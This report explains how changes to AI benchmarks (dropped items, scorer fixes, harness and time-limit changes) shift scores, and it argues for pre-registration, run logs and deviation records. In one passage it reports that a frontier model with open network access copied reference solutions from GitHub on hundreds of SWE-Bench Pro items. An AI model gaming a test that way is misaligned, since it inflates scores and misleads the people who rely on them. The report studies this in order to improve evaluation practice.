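# Reporting changes to a benchmark in AI evaluations: logging, justifying and disclosing deviations

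## What a benchmark score depends on and what counts as a deviation

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a stated way of grading the answers. A model's benchmark score is the share of tasks it gets right. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies cite these scores when they announce new models, and their customers use them to decide which tools to buy.

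Evaluators usually report a benchmark score with the benchmark's name and little else, but two groups that report scores under the same name have often run slightly different tests. One group may leave out tasks that crash on its machines, while another may give the model more time or fix a bug in the grading code. A reader who doesn't know about those changes can't tell what the score measures or whether it is comparable with other groups' scores.

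Much of the evidence on this problem comes from one family of coding benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 issues that human reviewers had screened. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 tasks in several programming languages, 731 of them public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the public set and cut it to 642 tasks.

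### One item, from prompt to score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, with the material needed to grade it. OpenAI gives the example of SWE-bench item 14520, which comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had complained that a function accepts an argument called "copy" but ignores it. The item contains that complaint, the project's code from before the fix, the fix that the maintainers merged, and two groups of tests. The merged fix is the reference solution, meaning a known correct answer. The first group of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets the complaint and the code but not the tests.

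A language model cannot open files or run commands by itself. The software around it, which many papers call a scaffold and this report calls the harness, does that. The harness includes the prompts, tools, control loop, retries and limits. It puts the complaint into a prompt, runs whatever command the model writes, returns the output, and repeats until the model submits or reaches a limit. The limits are part of the configuration, which is the settings of the run, such as model version, sampling settings, token budget, time limit and number of attempts. A token is a short chunk of text. *SWE-bench Verified*, where the research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs, reports a budget of 2 million uncached tokens per item.

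This produces a patch, a set of edits to the code, which the scorer grades as a pass or a fail. A scorer can be code, an answer key or a second model acting as judge. For SWE-bench it is a program that applies the patch, runs both groups of tests and gives credit only if every test passes. Passing every test is nearly impossible on item 14520, because the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the model is not shown.

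The evaluator then aggregates the results by counting the passes and dividing by the number of items. Even this step involves decisions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed a trial from the denominator if the infrastructure failed. When Epoch AI compared companies that serve models over the internet, it counted the companies' errors as wrong answers. Both rules are defensible, but they can give different percentages from the same log files.

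### How far each part moves the number

A benchmark score depends on the text of the items. SWE-Bench Pro adds human-written requirements and interface descriptions to each issue, so that a model knows which function names the tests call. When Deng and colleagues removed those additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The score also depends on which items are included. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. OpenAI found that scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, which fits the removal of impossible items, though an easier mix might explain some of the overall increase.

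The configuration can matter just as much. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 41.8% in their main results and 25.9% in an analysis that capped spending at $2 per attempt. Other settings have little effect. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%. That spread is too small to distinguish from noise on so few questions.

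The score also depends on the scorer. Dan and colleagues describe a correct patch that failed under the old grading program but passed unchanged under the repaired one. The old program could not install its hidden tests if the model had edited a particular test file, and 44 runs failed for that reason. A different standard of correctness would also change the score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review patches that SWE-bench's automated grader had passed, and the maintainers would have refused to merge many of them.

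The best-known comparison of harnesses is probably Epoch AI's. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI's figures use a percent sign, which could also mean relative changes, but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives them as points and describes the bar chart behind them, with scores from about 55% to about 72% across three scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also read them as points in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

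Those are maximum differences for two models, though, and most harness swaps in newer work had smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models through three widely used harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed to estimate how much of a gap is due to chance. On the larger of their two sets of Verified items, which four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. They cite an earlier experiment in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged set-up spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gap of a few points between two harnesses, each run once, may be due to chance. Some gaps were larger. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another, the latter on a set of only 45 hard items.

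Dan and colleagues saw something similar on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the gap between the highest and lowest scores across three harnesses was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for a second and 7.5 for a third. The third model was also the weakest, which fits Epoch AI's remark that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often explains more of the score than the model does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports nearly the opposite: across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to frontier models of comparable strength, and including weak models in a comparison naturally produces large model effects. The harness's influence also depends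 on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds and found it to be 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, with a wide margin of error for the lower figure. An evaluator who swaps the harness therefore cannot assume that the swap is harmless.

Using the developer's own harness doesn't always reproduce its reported score either. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* measured GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with a plain command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Something else in the set-up, or chance, accounts for the remaining three points.

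Which items a score covers can change it very little or a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness passed 422 of 447 items (94.4%) in Liu and Han's test, and 95.1% of the 391 items that all three harnesses had completed. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% on the whole of SWE-Bench Pro V2 and 58.8% on the 51 items that Dan and colleagues set apart as hard. Either figure could be quoted as "the SWE-Bench Pro V2 score" and still describe a real run.

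### Where deviations occur

A deviation is any difference between the evaluation as specified and the evaluation as run, scored or reported. The word implies no blame. Deviations fall into four groups according to where they occur.

An evaluator can change a benchmark's data by dropping, editing or replacing items. For example, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not work reliably on its infrastructure.

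**Scoring code.** The evaluator changes the tests, the answer key, the judging model or the program that reads the results. In SWE-Bench Pro, a program that reads the results cut off test names at the first parenthesis until Dan and colleagues fixed it for version 2. Anyone who fixed this in a private copy of version 1 would have used a different scorer from everyone else.

**Configuration.** This group covers the settings of the run and, for sorting deviations, the choice of harness. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per item. Doubling that would be a deviation, though its effect on the score would sometimes be small. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 78 runs reached the limit and 65 of them still passed, so extra time could have added at most 13 passes, or 2 points.

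A deviation in **analysis or reporting** changes how scores are calculated or presented but leaves the runs and grades as they were. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, turned out to have errors in 43% of the items in its three lower tiers. When Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, it rescales the FrontierMath results so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%.

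Hidden tests could belong to either of the first two groups, because they come with the item but are used to score answers to it. The simplest convention is to count removing an item as a data change and editing its tests as a scoring change.

### Open choices, disclosed deviations and undisclosed alterations

Whether a choice counts as a deviation depends on what the specification fixed. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts any kind of system, from a simple loop to one that generates several solutions and reviews them. SWE-bench also has a "Bash Only" comparison, in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Using Claude Code is therefore allowed on the open leaderboard but is a deviation in the Bash Only comparison.

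Benchmarks often leave some settings for the evaluator to choose. Epoch AI looked at four popular software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt template in each, with default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. None of these choices broke a rule, but evaluators still have to state the settings they chose, because the score depends on them and they can't be inferred from the benchmark's name.

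A deviation is disclosed when the evaluator departs from something the specification fixes and reports the departure with the score. Epoch AI's 484-item run is an example, because readers can see what was decided even if they disagree with it. Its page gives the number of missing items and the reason, identifies one other item with an amended list of tests, and includes a dated version history.

An undisclosed alteration is a change to the test that affects the meaning of the score and is not reported with it. Epoch AI's run is a disclosed deviation, but the same code and percentage could have made it an undisclosed alteration if Epoch AI had labelled the result only "SWE-bench Verified". Intent doesn't matter, because an engineer who forgets to mention a longer time limit leaves readers as badly informed as one who hides it. It is difficult to judge whether a change affects the meaning of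 the score, since the person judging is usually the one who made the change and would like the result to stand. That is a good reason to report even changes that look trivial.

### Why the norm is disclosure and not a ban

Running every benchmark exactly as published would avoid these shifts in score, but it would also keep the faults that published benchmarks contain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* report audits that found broken items in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder describes an item from the second audit whose task description called for a single space while the hidden test required two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. An evaluator who knows this and runs the item unchanged without disclosing the fault is publishing a score they know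 to be too low.

Faults can also push scores up. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with an open network connection had copied reference solutions from GitHub word for word on 351 of the items it solved. Once they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those items. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on the 731-item benchmark, and a rule against changing the set-up would have kept them all in the score.

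One argument for a ban on changes is that scores aren't comparable if everyone repairs a private copy of the benchmark. Epoch AI considers one standard harness usually enough for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues also endorse fixed set-ups, but they ask the field for disclosure rather than uniformity, because the design of any standard harness interacts with the models in it. The two ideas are compatible, since a fixed protocol can be the default and evaluators can disclose any departures from it. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

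That second score matters because disclosure alone does not make two results comparable. A reader who learns that a developer left out 23 items knows that the score is not quite the standard one, but not whether the omission changed it by a tenth of a point or by four points.

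## Fixing the evaluation plan before the run

Leaving out 23 items is a deviation only if an earlier document included them. Without such a document, nobody can tell whether the evaluator changed the plan or followed it. Even the evaluator may not know, because they may honestly remember having intended to leave the items out all along.

A benchmark's published specification leaves many choices open. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items and the machine crashes on 20 of the rest. The score is 80.0% if crashes count as failures and 83.3% if they are excluded from the denominator. An evaluator who calculates both figures before choosing a rule will be tempted by the higher one. Repeated runs create the same temptation. If the scores of ten runs lie symmetrically around their average, the best run beats that average by about half the spread between the best and worst. With a spread like that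 of the reruns Liu and Han cite, reporting only the best run would add one to three points without any improvement in the model.

The remedy is to pre-specify the benchmark, which means fixing its items, scorer, configuration and analysis before seeing the results. Pre-registration adds evidence of when the plan was fixed, because the evaluator deposits it in a repository that timestamps it and keeps that version unchanged.

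### What to freeze

The table shows how an evaluator might fill in a plan for a coding benchmark.

| Part of the plan | Example entry | What the evaluator could otherwise do later |
|---|---|---|
| Item list | 500 item names, and the hash of the file that contains the items | Drop or reword items |
| Scorer | Grading code at one saved version; for a judging model, its version and prompt | Loosen a test that the model narrowly failed |
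| Configuration | Model version, harness version, temperature, 2 million tokens and 50 minutes per item, no internet access | Raise the time limit after seeing timeouts |
| Number of attempts | Three per item | Add attempts until the score looks good |
| Exclusion rules | The reference-solution rule below; rerun a crashed trial twice, then count it as a failure | Choose the denominator |
| Main metric | Pass rate averaged over all attempts | Promote the most flattering of several figures |
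| Analysis | Comparison with one named earlier model on the same items, with a 95% confidence interval | Pick a weaker model to compare with |

A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hashed file should contain the prompts, tests and reference solutions as well as the item names, because otherwise someone could rewrite a test without changing the hash.

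Hashing also lets an evaluator commit to a plan publicly without leaking secret test items. The evaluator publishes the hash and keeps the file private, and an auditor who later gets access to the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If each item is hashed separately and the items are short, the evaluator should first add a long random string to each one, because outsiders could otherwise hash guesses until one matched. A matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged, and its items may still be faulty.

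The number of attempts means little unless the plan also states the metric. A model that solves an item half the time averages 50% over three attempts, but it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once. A plan that specifies only "three attempts" allows either figure to be reported.

Gaps like that are hard to spot by rereading the plan. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024), a guide by two psychologists to reporting deviations, suggests drafting the analysis code before registering and, if the team has the skills, trying it on simulated data. Writing the code helps reveal gaps because the team has to decide, for example, how to handle timeouts before the script can calculate a percentage.

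### Writing an exclusion rule

A promise to "remove broken items" binds nobody, because the evaluator can decide what counts as broken after seeing which items the model failed. A usable rule would lead two people working separately to the same list. Here is one for a coding benchmark:

Before running the model under test, apply each item's reference solution three times, each time in a fresh copy of the item's environment, and grade each run with the registered scorer. If the solution fails all three runs, drop the item for every model. If it passes some runs and fails others, keep the item and list it as unstable. If the machine crashes before the scorer returns a result, repeat that run. After five crashes on the same item, drop the item and list it separately. Drop no item for any other reason.

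This rule is outcome-blind because the model under test hasn't run yet, so whoever applies the rule does not know how the choice affects that model's score. Dropping an item "for every model" ensures that every model's score has the same denominator.

Requiring three failures protects sound items with unreliable tests. Suppose an item's tests fail at random one time in ten, perhaps because a server is slow. The reference solution will fail three times in a row with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A rule that dropped items after any failure in three runs would discard this one 27% of the time. However, the three-failure rule also keeps most half-broken items. If the reference solution fails half the time, the item is kept with probability 7/8.

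The rule also misses any fault that the reference solution doesn't expose. The scikit-learn item with the undisclosed warning text would stay in, because the maintainers' fix contains the exact wording the test checks for. Excluding such items requires a separate rule and reviewers who haven't seen the model's results.

Willroth and Atherton used a mechanical rule to exclude responses from their survey of journal editors. They registered two exclusion criteria and applied them to the 44 editors who agreed to take part. They excluded four who had completed less than 10% of the survey and six more who had spent under two minutes on it, which left 34. Other cut-offs would have been just as reasonable, but a reader can check that these were set in advance.

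### PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, have turned pre-registration into a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, with a checklist for each step. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team writes down why it is running the evaluation, what it wants to measure and how certain the result has to be, and what resources it has.
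2. **Evaluation design.** It surveys the available methods, chooses one with a better reason than popularity, and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It drafts a plan and circulates it for comment. At step 3.2 it submits the plan to a time-stamped repository, minus sensitive details such as the names of team members.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, adjusts the protocol if the pilot exposes problems, documents the adjustments, and then runs the full evaluation and cleans the data.
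5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how uncertain the results are.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions, reviews its own process and decides what to do next. At step 6.4 it files the final report alongside the original plan and explains every deviation.

The two registrations, at 3.2 and 6.4, are the desirable minimum. Teams that work in short cycles can use a lighter variant based on a version-control system such as GitHub, which stores every edit to the plan. They go quickly through phases 1 to 3, register, collect feedback and revise before going through all six phases. But the dates in a Git history come from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the history, so the team still needs a copy of the plan somewhere it doesn't control.

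A team that cannot publish its plan, for instance because the evaluation covers dangerous capabilities, can register it privately with a trusted third party or a review board.

Step 5.1 of the protocol allows the team to revise its inclusion and exclusion criteria after looking at the data, provided it documents the change. That flexibility makes sense for the wide range of evaluations Carro and colleagues have in mind, including open-ended searches for harmful behaviour, but it is too loose for a benchmark score. An evaluator who reports a percentage under a benchmark's name would do better to apply the registered exclusions to the main score and report any revised figure separately.

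An obvious objection is that registration takes time and money. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly moves work earlier, and that discovering a missing measurement is cheaper before an expensive run than after it. They concede that their protocol may take more resources than the alternatives and doesn't suit very short timelines or routine evaluations with settled methods. Many benchmark runs are routine, so the exemption could cover a large share of published scores. A standing plan would reduce this problem. Willroth and Atherton recommend that laboratories register their standard operating procedures once. An evaluator could do the same for each benchmark, adding only the model version and date for each new run.

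Evaluators can still explore under a fixed plan if they use different items for exploration and for the final measurement. This answers another objection, that a fixed plan prevents the trial and error with prompts and tools needed to get a good score from a new model. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes a similar point about machine learning, where deciding on the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying up front which tests a team will use to check progress during development and which it will save for the finished model. The evaluator can then adjust the harness freely on the development items and has to freeze it only before using the others.

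A plan registered after the run is harder to deal with. An evaluator could run the benchmark, see a result they like, and then register the set-up that produced it. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes, and after even a minor change the plan would no longer match the finished run. This helps when a run takes months, but much less when anyone can rerun the benchmark overnight.

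*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard for studies that use language models to produce or label data, where a researcher can adjust the prompt until the desired result appears. The researcher registers the experiment and a list of eligible models, then runs the experiment on the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody outside the developer can have tuned the set-up on that model before its release. Independent benchmark evaluators could adopt this protocol as it is. Developers could not, because they have their own models long before release, but an outside body could give them similar credibility by releasing the test items only after they register their plan.

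Carro and colleagues tried out PREP-Eval on six cases, five reconstructed from existing studies and one hypothetical. The cases illustrate how to fill in the protocol, but they don't show whether it changes what evaluators report. Evidence on that has to come from fields where researchers have been registering plans for longer.

### What registration achieved in medicine and psychology

Laws in the United States and many other places require researchers to register a clinical trial and its outcomes, the things they will measure. The primary outcome plays much the same role as the main metric of a benchmark.

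In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those planned in a protocol from before the trial started, or in the registry entry if they found no such protocol. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

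Even by that lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not declared as new, an average of more than five per trial. Some of these changes were probably harmful. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of the direction of such switches, which favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

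The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter. Editors at one of those two replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at another journal objected that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but the team had only asked researchers to declare any changes to their plans.

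So registration did not prevent undeclared switching in these journals. The team could detect the switching only because they had dated lists of outcomes to compare with the articles. For one trial they found three different lists from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, which is a good reason to keep a benchmark plan in a single place.

Psychologists usually register their plans voluntarily, and their record is no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 23 articles, based on 38 plans, that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

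Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies), which are also easy to change late in a benchmark evaluation. These counts may be too low, because the raters gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, and almost any study would comply with a loose enough plan.

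When Claesen and colleagues wrote to the authors, the explanations included reviewers' suggestions, honest mistakes and details that had seemed too trivial to report. Claesen and colleagues do not accuse anyone of cheating. Practice may have improved since, though the later samples are tiny. They cite a check of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, which found undisclosed deviations in 65%. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

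It is less clear whether registration changes the results. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons in which registered work had a lower share of positive findings than other work: 64% against 79%, 48% against 66%, and 44% against 96%. The last and largest gap is for registered reports, where the journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before anyone collects data. This removes the pressure to find something publishable as well as the freedom to change the analysis, so the gap can't be attributed to the plan alone. When the same paper compared registered studies with similar unregistered ones, it did not find a lower share of positive results among the registered studies.

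A pre-registration label can mislead readers. *Its Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a psychology article whose abstract described the study as pre-registered, although its statistical evidence did not come from the registered analysis. Outside readers noticed the discrepancy because the plan was public. The label "pre-registered evaluation" on a benchmark score would deserve the same suspicion until someone had compared the registered plan with the report.

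### When to depart from the plan

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that registration neither guarantees statistical rigour nor is necessary for it, and that following a plan strictly can lock researchers into a faulty procedure. The second objection clearly applies to benchmarks, since the registered scorer may turn out to reject correct answers. But it is an objection to following the plan rigidly, which the main advocates of registration don't ask for.

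Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate, and all of them have counterparts in benchmark work:

- **Unforeseen events:** the provider withdraws the model version halfway through the run.
- **Errors in the plan:** someone typed a time limit of 5 minutes and meant 50.
- **Missing information:** nobody wrote down how to treat timeouts.
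- **Violated assumptions:** the confidence interval treats items as independent, but many come from the same project and fail together.
- **False auxiliary hypotheses:** the plan relied on the scorer accepting any correct answer, and it doesn't.

Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to show that a claim is false if it is false. If the claim is that a model can program, blocking a website from which the model has been copying solutions increases the test's severity, while dropping items because the model failed them reduces it.

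Willroth and Atherton offer a more practical criterion. A deviation is probably justifiable if the evaluation cannot go ahead without it or if it unequivocally improves the quality of the work. Otherwise, the team should keep to the plan for the main result and report the alternative as a supplement. One article in Claesen and colleagues' sample handled an unplanned exclusion almost ideally. The article reported that eight participants had failed a check named in the plan, that the researchers had also removed four others who ignored the instructions, and that including those four would not have changed any of the results.

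The timing of a deviation matters as much as the reason for it. Willroth and Atherton distinguish deviations made before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone looks at the data, after someone has looked but before the planned results are known, and after the results are known. The risk of bias rises once the team has seen the data. The team can file a dated update to the plan until the results are known, but after that it should leave the plan alone and report the change as a deviation. If the plan didn't cover a point, Willroth and Atherton call the choice an "unregistered step" and list it separately. Their template for reporting all this asks for the original wording and the likely effect on the reader's interpretation, among other things.

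Many researchers fear that a list of deviations will count against them. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of those who had never registered a study worried that deviations would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had registered one reported that this had happened to them. The editors whom Willroth and Atherton surveyed were more forgiving of deviations that were disclosed. On a scale from 1 (a significant negative impact on their view of a manuscript) to 5 (a significant positive impact), they rated disclosed deviations 3.3 on average and deviations that came to light only during peer review 1.3. The analysis included only 34 of the 170 editors contacted, and editors who like pre-registration may well have been more likely to respond.

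## Recording every change to data, code and configuration

A team can disclose a deviation only if it remembers making one, and few people remember a changed time limit three weeks later. Readers know even less, because they have only what the team published. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon with two reports and the benchmark's repository, trying to decide which of two published SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were for nominally the same model but differed by about ten points, and they still couldn't decide. The two evaluators had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had since been moved to different code.

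### What benchmark papers leave out

The pair then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, asking whether someone with only the paper and its public repository could work out what the authors had run. Eight introduced benchmarks for agents, which use tools over many steps, and four introduced older tests without tools. One auditor went through each paper once and scored five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed).

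| Field | What full marks require | Mean, agent papers | Mean, older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per item | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
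| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The averages are rough, and the auditor doesn't seem to have applied the rules evenly. The paper for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks on cost for reporting the computing power used in training, but the SWE-bench paper, which also reports this, got zero. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, leaving out the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, lowers the agent average from 0.38 to 0.36, although they suggest that the field drags that average down.

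None of the eight agent papers reports what its runs cost. None identifies the exact container image (the packaged operating system and software in which the agent worked), so a reader could not fully reconstruct any of the eight set-ups. These papers introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of scores may give more detail or less.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They conclude that the harness should write the record automatically, because reviewers can't catch details that nobody wrote down.

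### What to save with each run

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), already covers most of the five steps needed for a complete record. It writes a log file for every benchmark it runs, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains.

The first step is for the harness to hash the item files it has just loaded and save the hash in the log with the item names. Inspect saves the dataset's name, location and item names, but the log fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* don't include a hash of the dataset. An evaluator can add one to the log's free-form metadata.

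The second step is to pin the scorer and harness to a commit, a saved version of the code that Git identifies by a hash. Inspect records the commit and sets a "dirty" flag if the working copy contained uncommitted changes. The flag doesn't preserve those changes, so a run meant for publication should start from a clean copy.

The framework and the packages that the code depends on also need fixed versions. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed two scoring functions that had awarded a perfect score whenever the correct answer became an empty string after clean-up. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baseline scores might shift. An evaluator who upgraded halfway through a comparison and recorded only "Inspect" could not find the cause of a shift in scores.

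Container images have a similar problem. Docker, a common container system, lets maintainers attach an existing tag such as "latest" to a new image. A Docker digest is a hash of the image, so it always refers to the same image. Publishing the build instructions is not enough to identify the image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the repository for MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, gives the build command, but each build can produce an image with a different digest.

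The third step is to save the full configuration, including default settings, which may change in the next version. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations in which one model judges the output of others, saves the exact command and the value of each key argument at run time, including defaults. Inspect can export the configuration from a log as a file for rerunning the same evaluation.

The fourth step is to keep the raw outputs and trajectories. With these, an evaluator can fix a faulty scorer and regrade the old answers without paying to generate new ones. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) treats logs as evidence about the evaluation as well as the model.

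*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the answers with the published ones. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's published answers were empty and had scored zero, but in the rerun the model gave real answers and got some of them right. From the published score alone, Pythia would have looked like a weak model. Inspect keeps each item's conversation, but by default it saves the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for errors. Evaluators who want all of them have to turn that on.

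The last step is to give the benchmark a new version number whenever its items, scorer or fixed settings change.

### What a hash proves

Matching hashes show that two teams had the same item file, but not that either team ran it. The harness might have loaded another copy or filtered out some items after loading, so the harness, rather than the person writing the report, should compute the hash. A hash also doesn't show when someone created the file. To establish that, the evaluator has to deposit the hash with a service that dates it independently, as in pre-registration.

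A file's hash can change even when every question stays the same, for example if someone saves the file with different line endings or sorts its rows. JudgeArena avoids some of these false alarms by computing a hash of the selected item numbers that doesn't depend on their order, so two runs with the same hash covered the same item numbers.

The same item numbers can still refer to different questions. In one of the HELM reruns, Batzner and colleagues followed the published procedure but got a different selection of items, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. They noticed because they had hashed the content of each item and found no overlap between the two sets. If the item numbers were row positions, a hash of the numbers would have matched. It is safer to hash the text of every item separately, sort those hashes and hash the sorted list, so that the final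 hash changes if a question is edited but not if the file is reordered.

### Writing an entry in the deviation log

Software can record that a setting changed, but it usually can't record why the change was justified or what the team knew at the time. The deviation log is for recording this information. It lists each deviation with its date, reason, author and effect on the score.

Suppose a plan gives a model one attempt at each of 500 items, with a limit of 30 minutes per item. About halfway through, an engineer notices that the tests are running slowly because another job is using the same machine. At that point 240 items have finished, 18 of them by reaching the limit. Another 10 are in progress and 250 are waiting. The engineer raises the limit to 60 minutes and writes this entry:

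| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:10 UTC |
| What changed | Time limit per item |
| Before and after | 30 minutes before, 60 minutes after |
| Reason | Tests take almost three times as long as in the pilot because another job is using the machine |
| Evidence | Timings for the same 20 test suites: median 4 minutes in the pilot, 11 minutes today. Names and trajectories of the 18 items that timed out |
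| Had anyone seen results? | Yes. The running pass rate, 61%, was on the screen |
| Who decided | The engineer on duty. The project lead, who had not seen the pass rate, approved it |
| Runs affected | Run 7 only. The 240 finished items had 30 minutes; the other 260 have 60 |
| Estimated effect | Probably upward, size unknown. Added 4 November: at most 2.2 points |

The estimate comes from the finished run, in which the model passed 312 of the 500 items, or 62.4%. Among the 260 items with the longer limit, 20 took more than 30 minutes, and the model passed 11 of those. If it had failed all 11 under the old limit, it would have scored 301 out of 500, or 60.2%, so the extra time added at most 2.2 points. The real figure may be lower, because a scorer can still pass unfinished work when time runs out, as happened in most of the timed-out Gemini runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

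But 62.4% is not a valid score under either limit, because about half the items had 30 minutes and the rest had 60. One repair is to rerun the 18 early timeouts with the longer limit. The team should include any that passed, because rerunning only the failures could raise the score but not lower it. If 5 of the 18 passed the first time and 9 pass in the rerun, the score becomes 316 out of 500, or 63.2%.

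If the team can, the better solution is to rerun everything on an idle machine with the original 30 minutes, because this follows the plan and fixes the actual fault, which was the slow machine.

Inspect can make this change during a run. The command in UK AISI's *Control Channel* is `inspect ctl config --time-limit 3600`, with the limit in seconds. The new limit applies to items in progress and those waiting, but items that have already timed out stay cancelled. The log records the time of the change, who made it, the old and new values, and a reason if the engineer gives one. Inspect also saves the limit that applied to each item, so the two groups are easy to separate later.

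Somebody still has to write down the evidence for a change, what results the team had seen before making it, and its estimated effect. Inspect can show scores during a run and grade unfinished items on request, so an engineer watching the screen will often have seen some results before making a change. A team that wants to avoid this should turn off live scores before it starts.

Some interventions belong in the log even though they change no settings. Inspect lets an operator pause a run, for example during a provider outage, so that items in progress wait before their next call to the model. The time limit keeps counting down during the pause, so a long pause can cause timeouts. An operator can also cancel a single stuck command, and the model then receives an ordinary timeout message and continues.

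Corrections should go into new dated entries, with the old text left in place. In the example, the estimate of 2.2 points has its own date because nobody could have known it when the limit changed.

### Version numbers and public records

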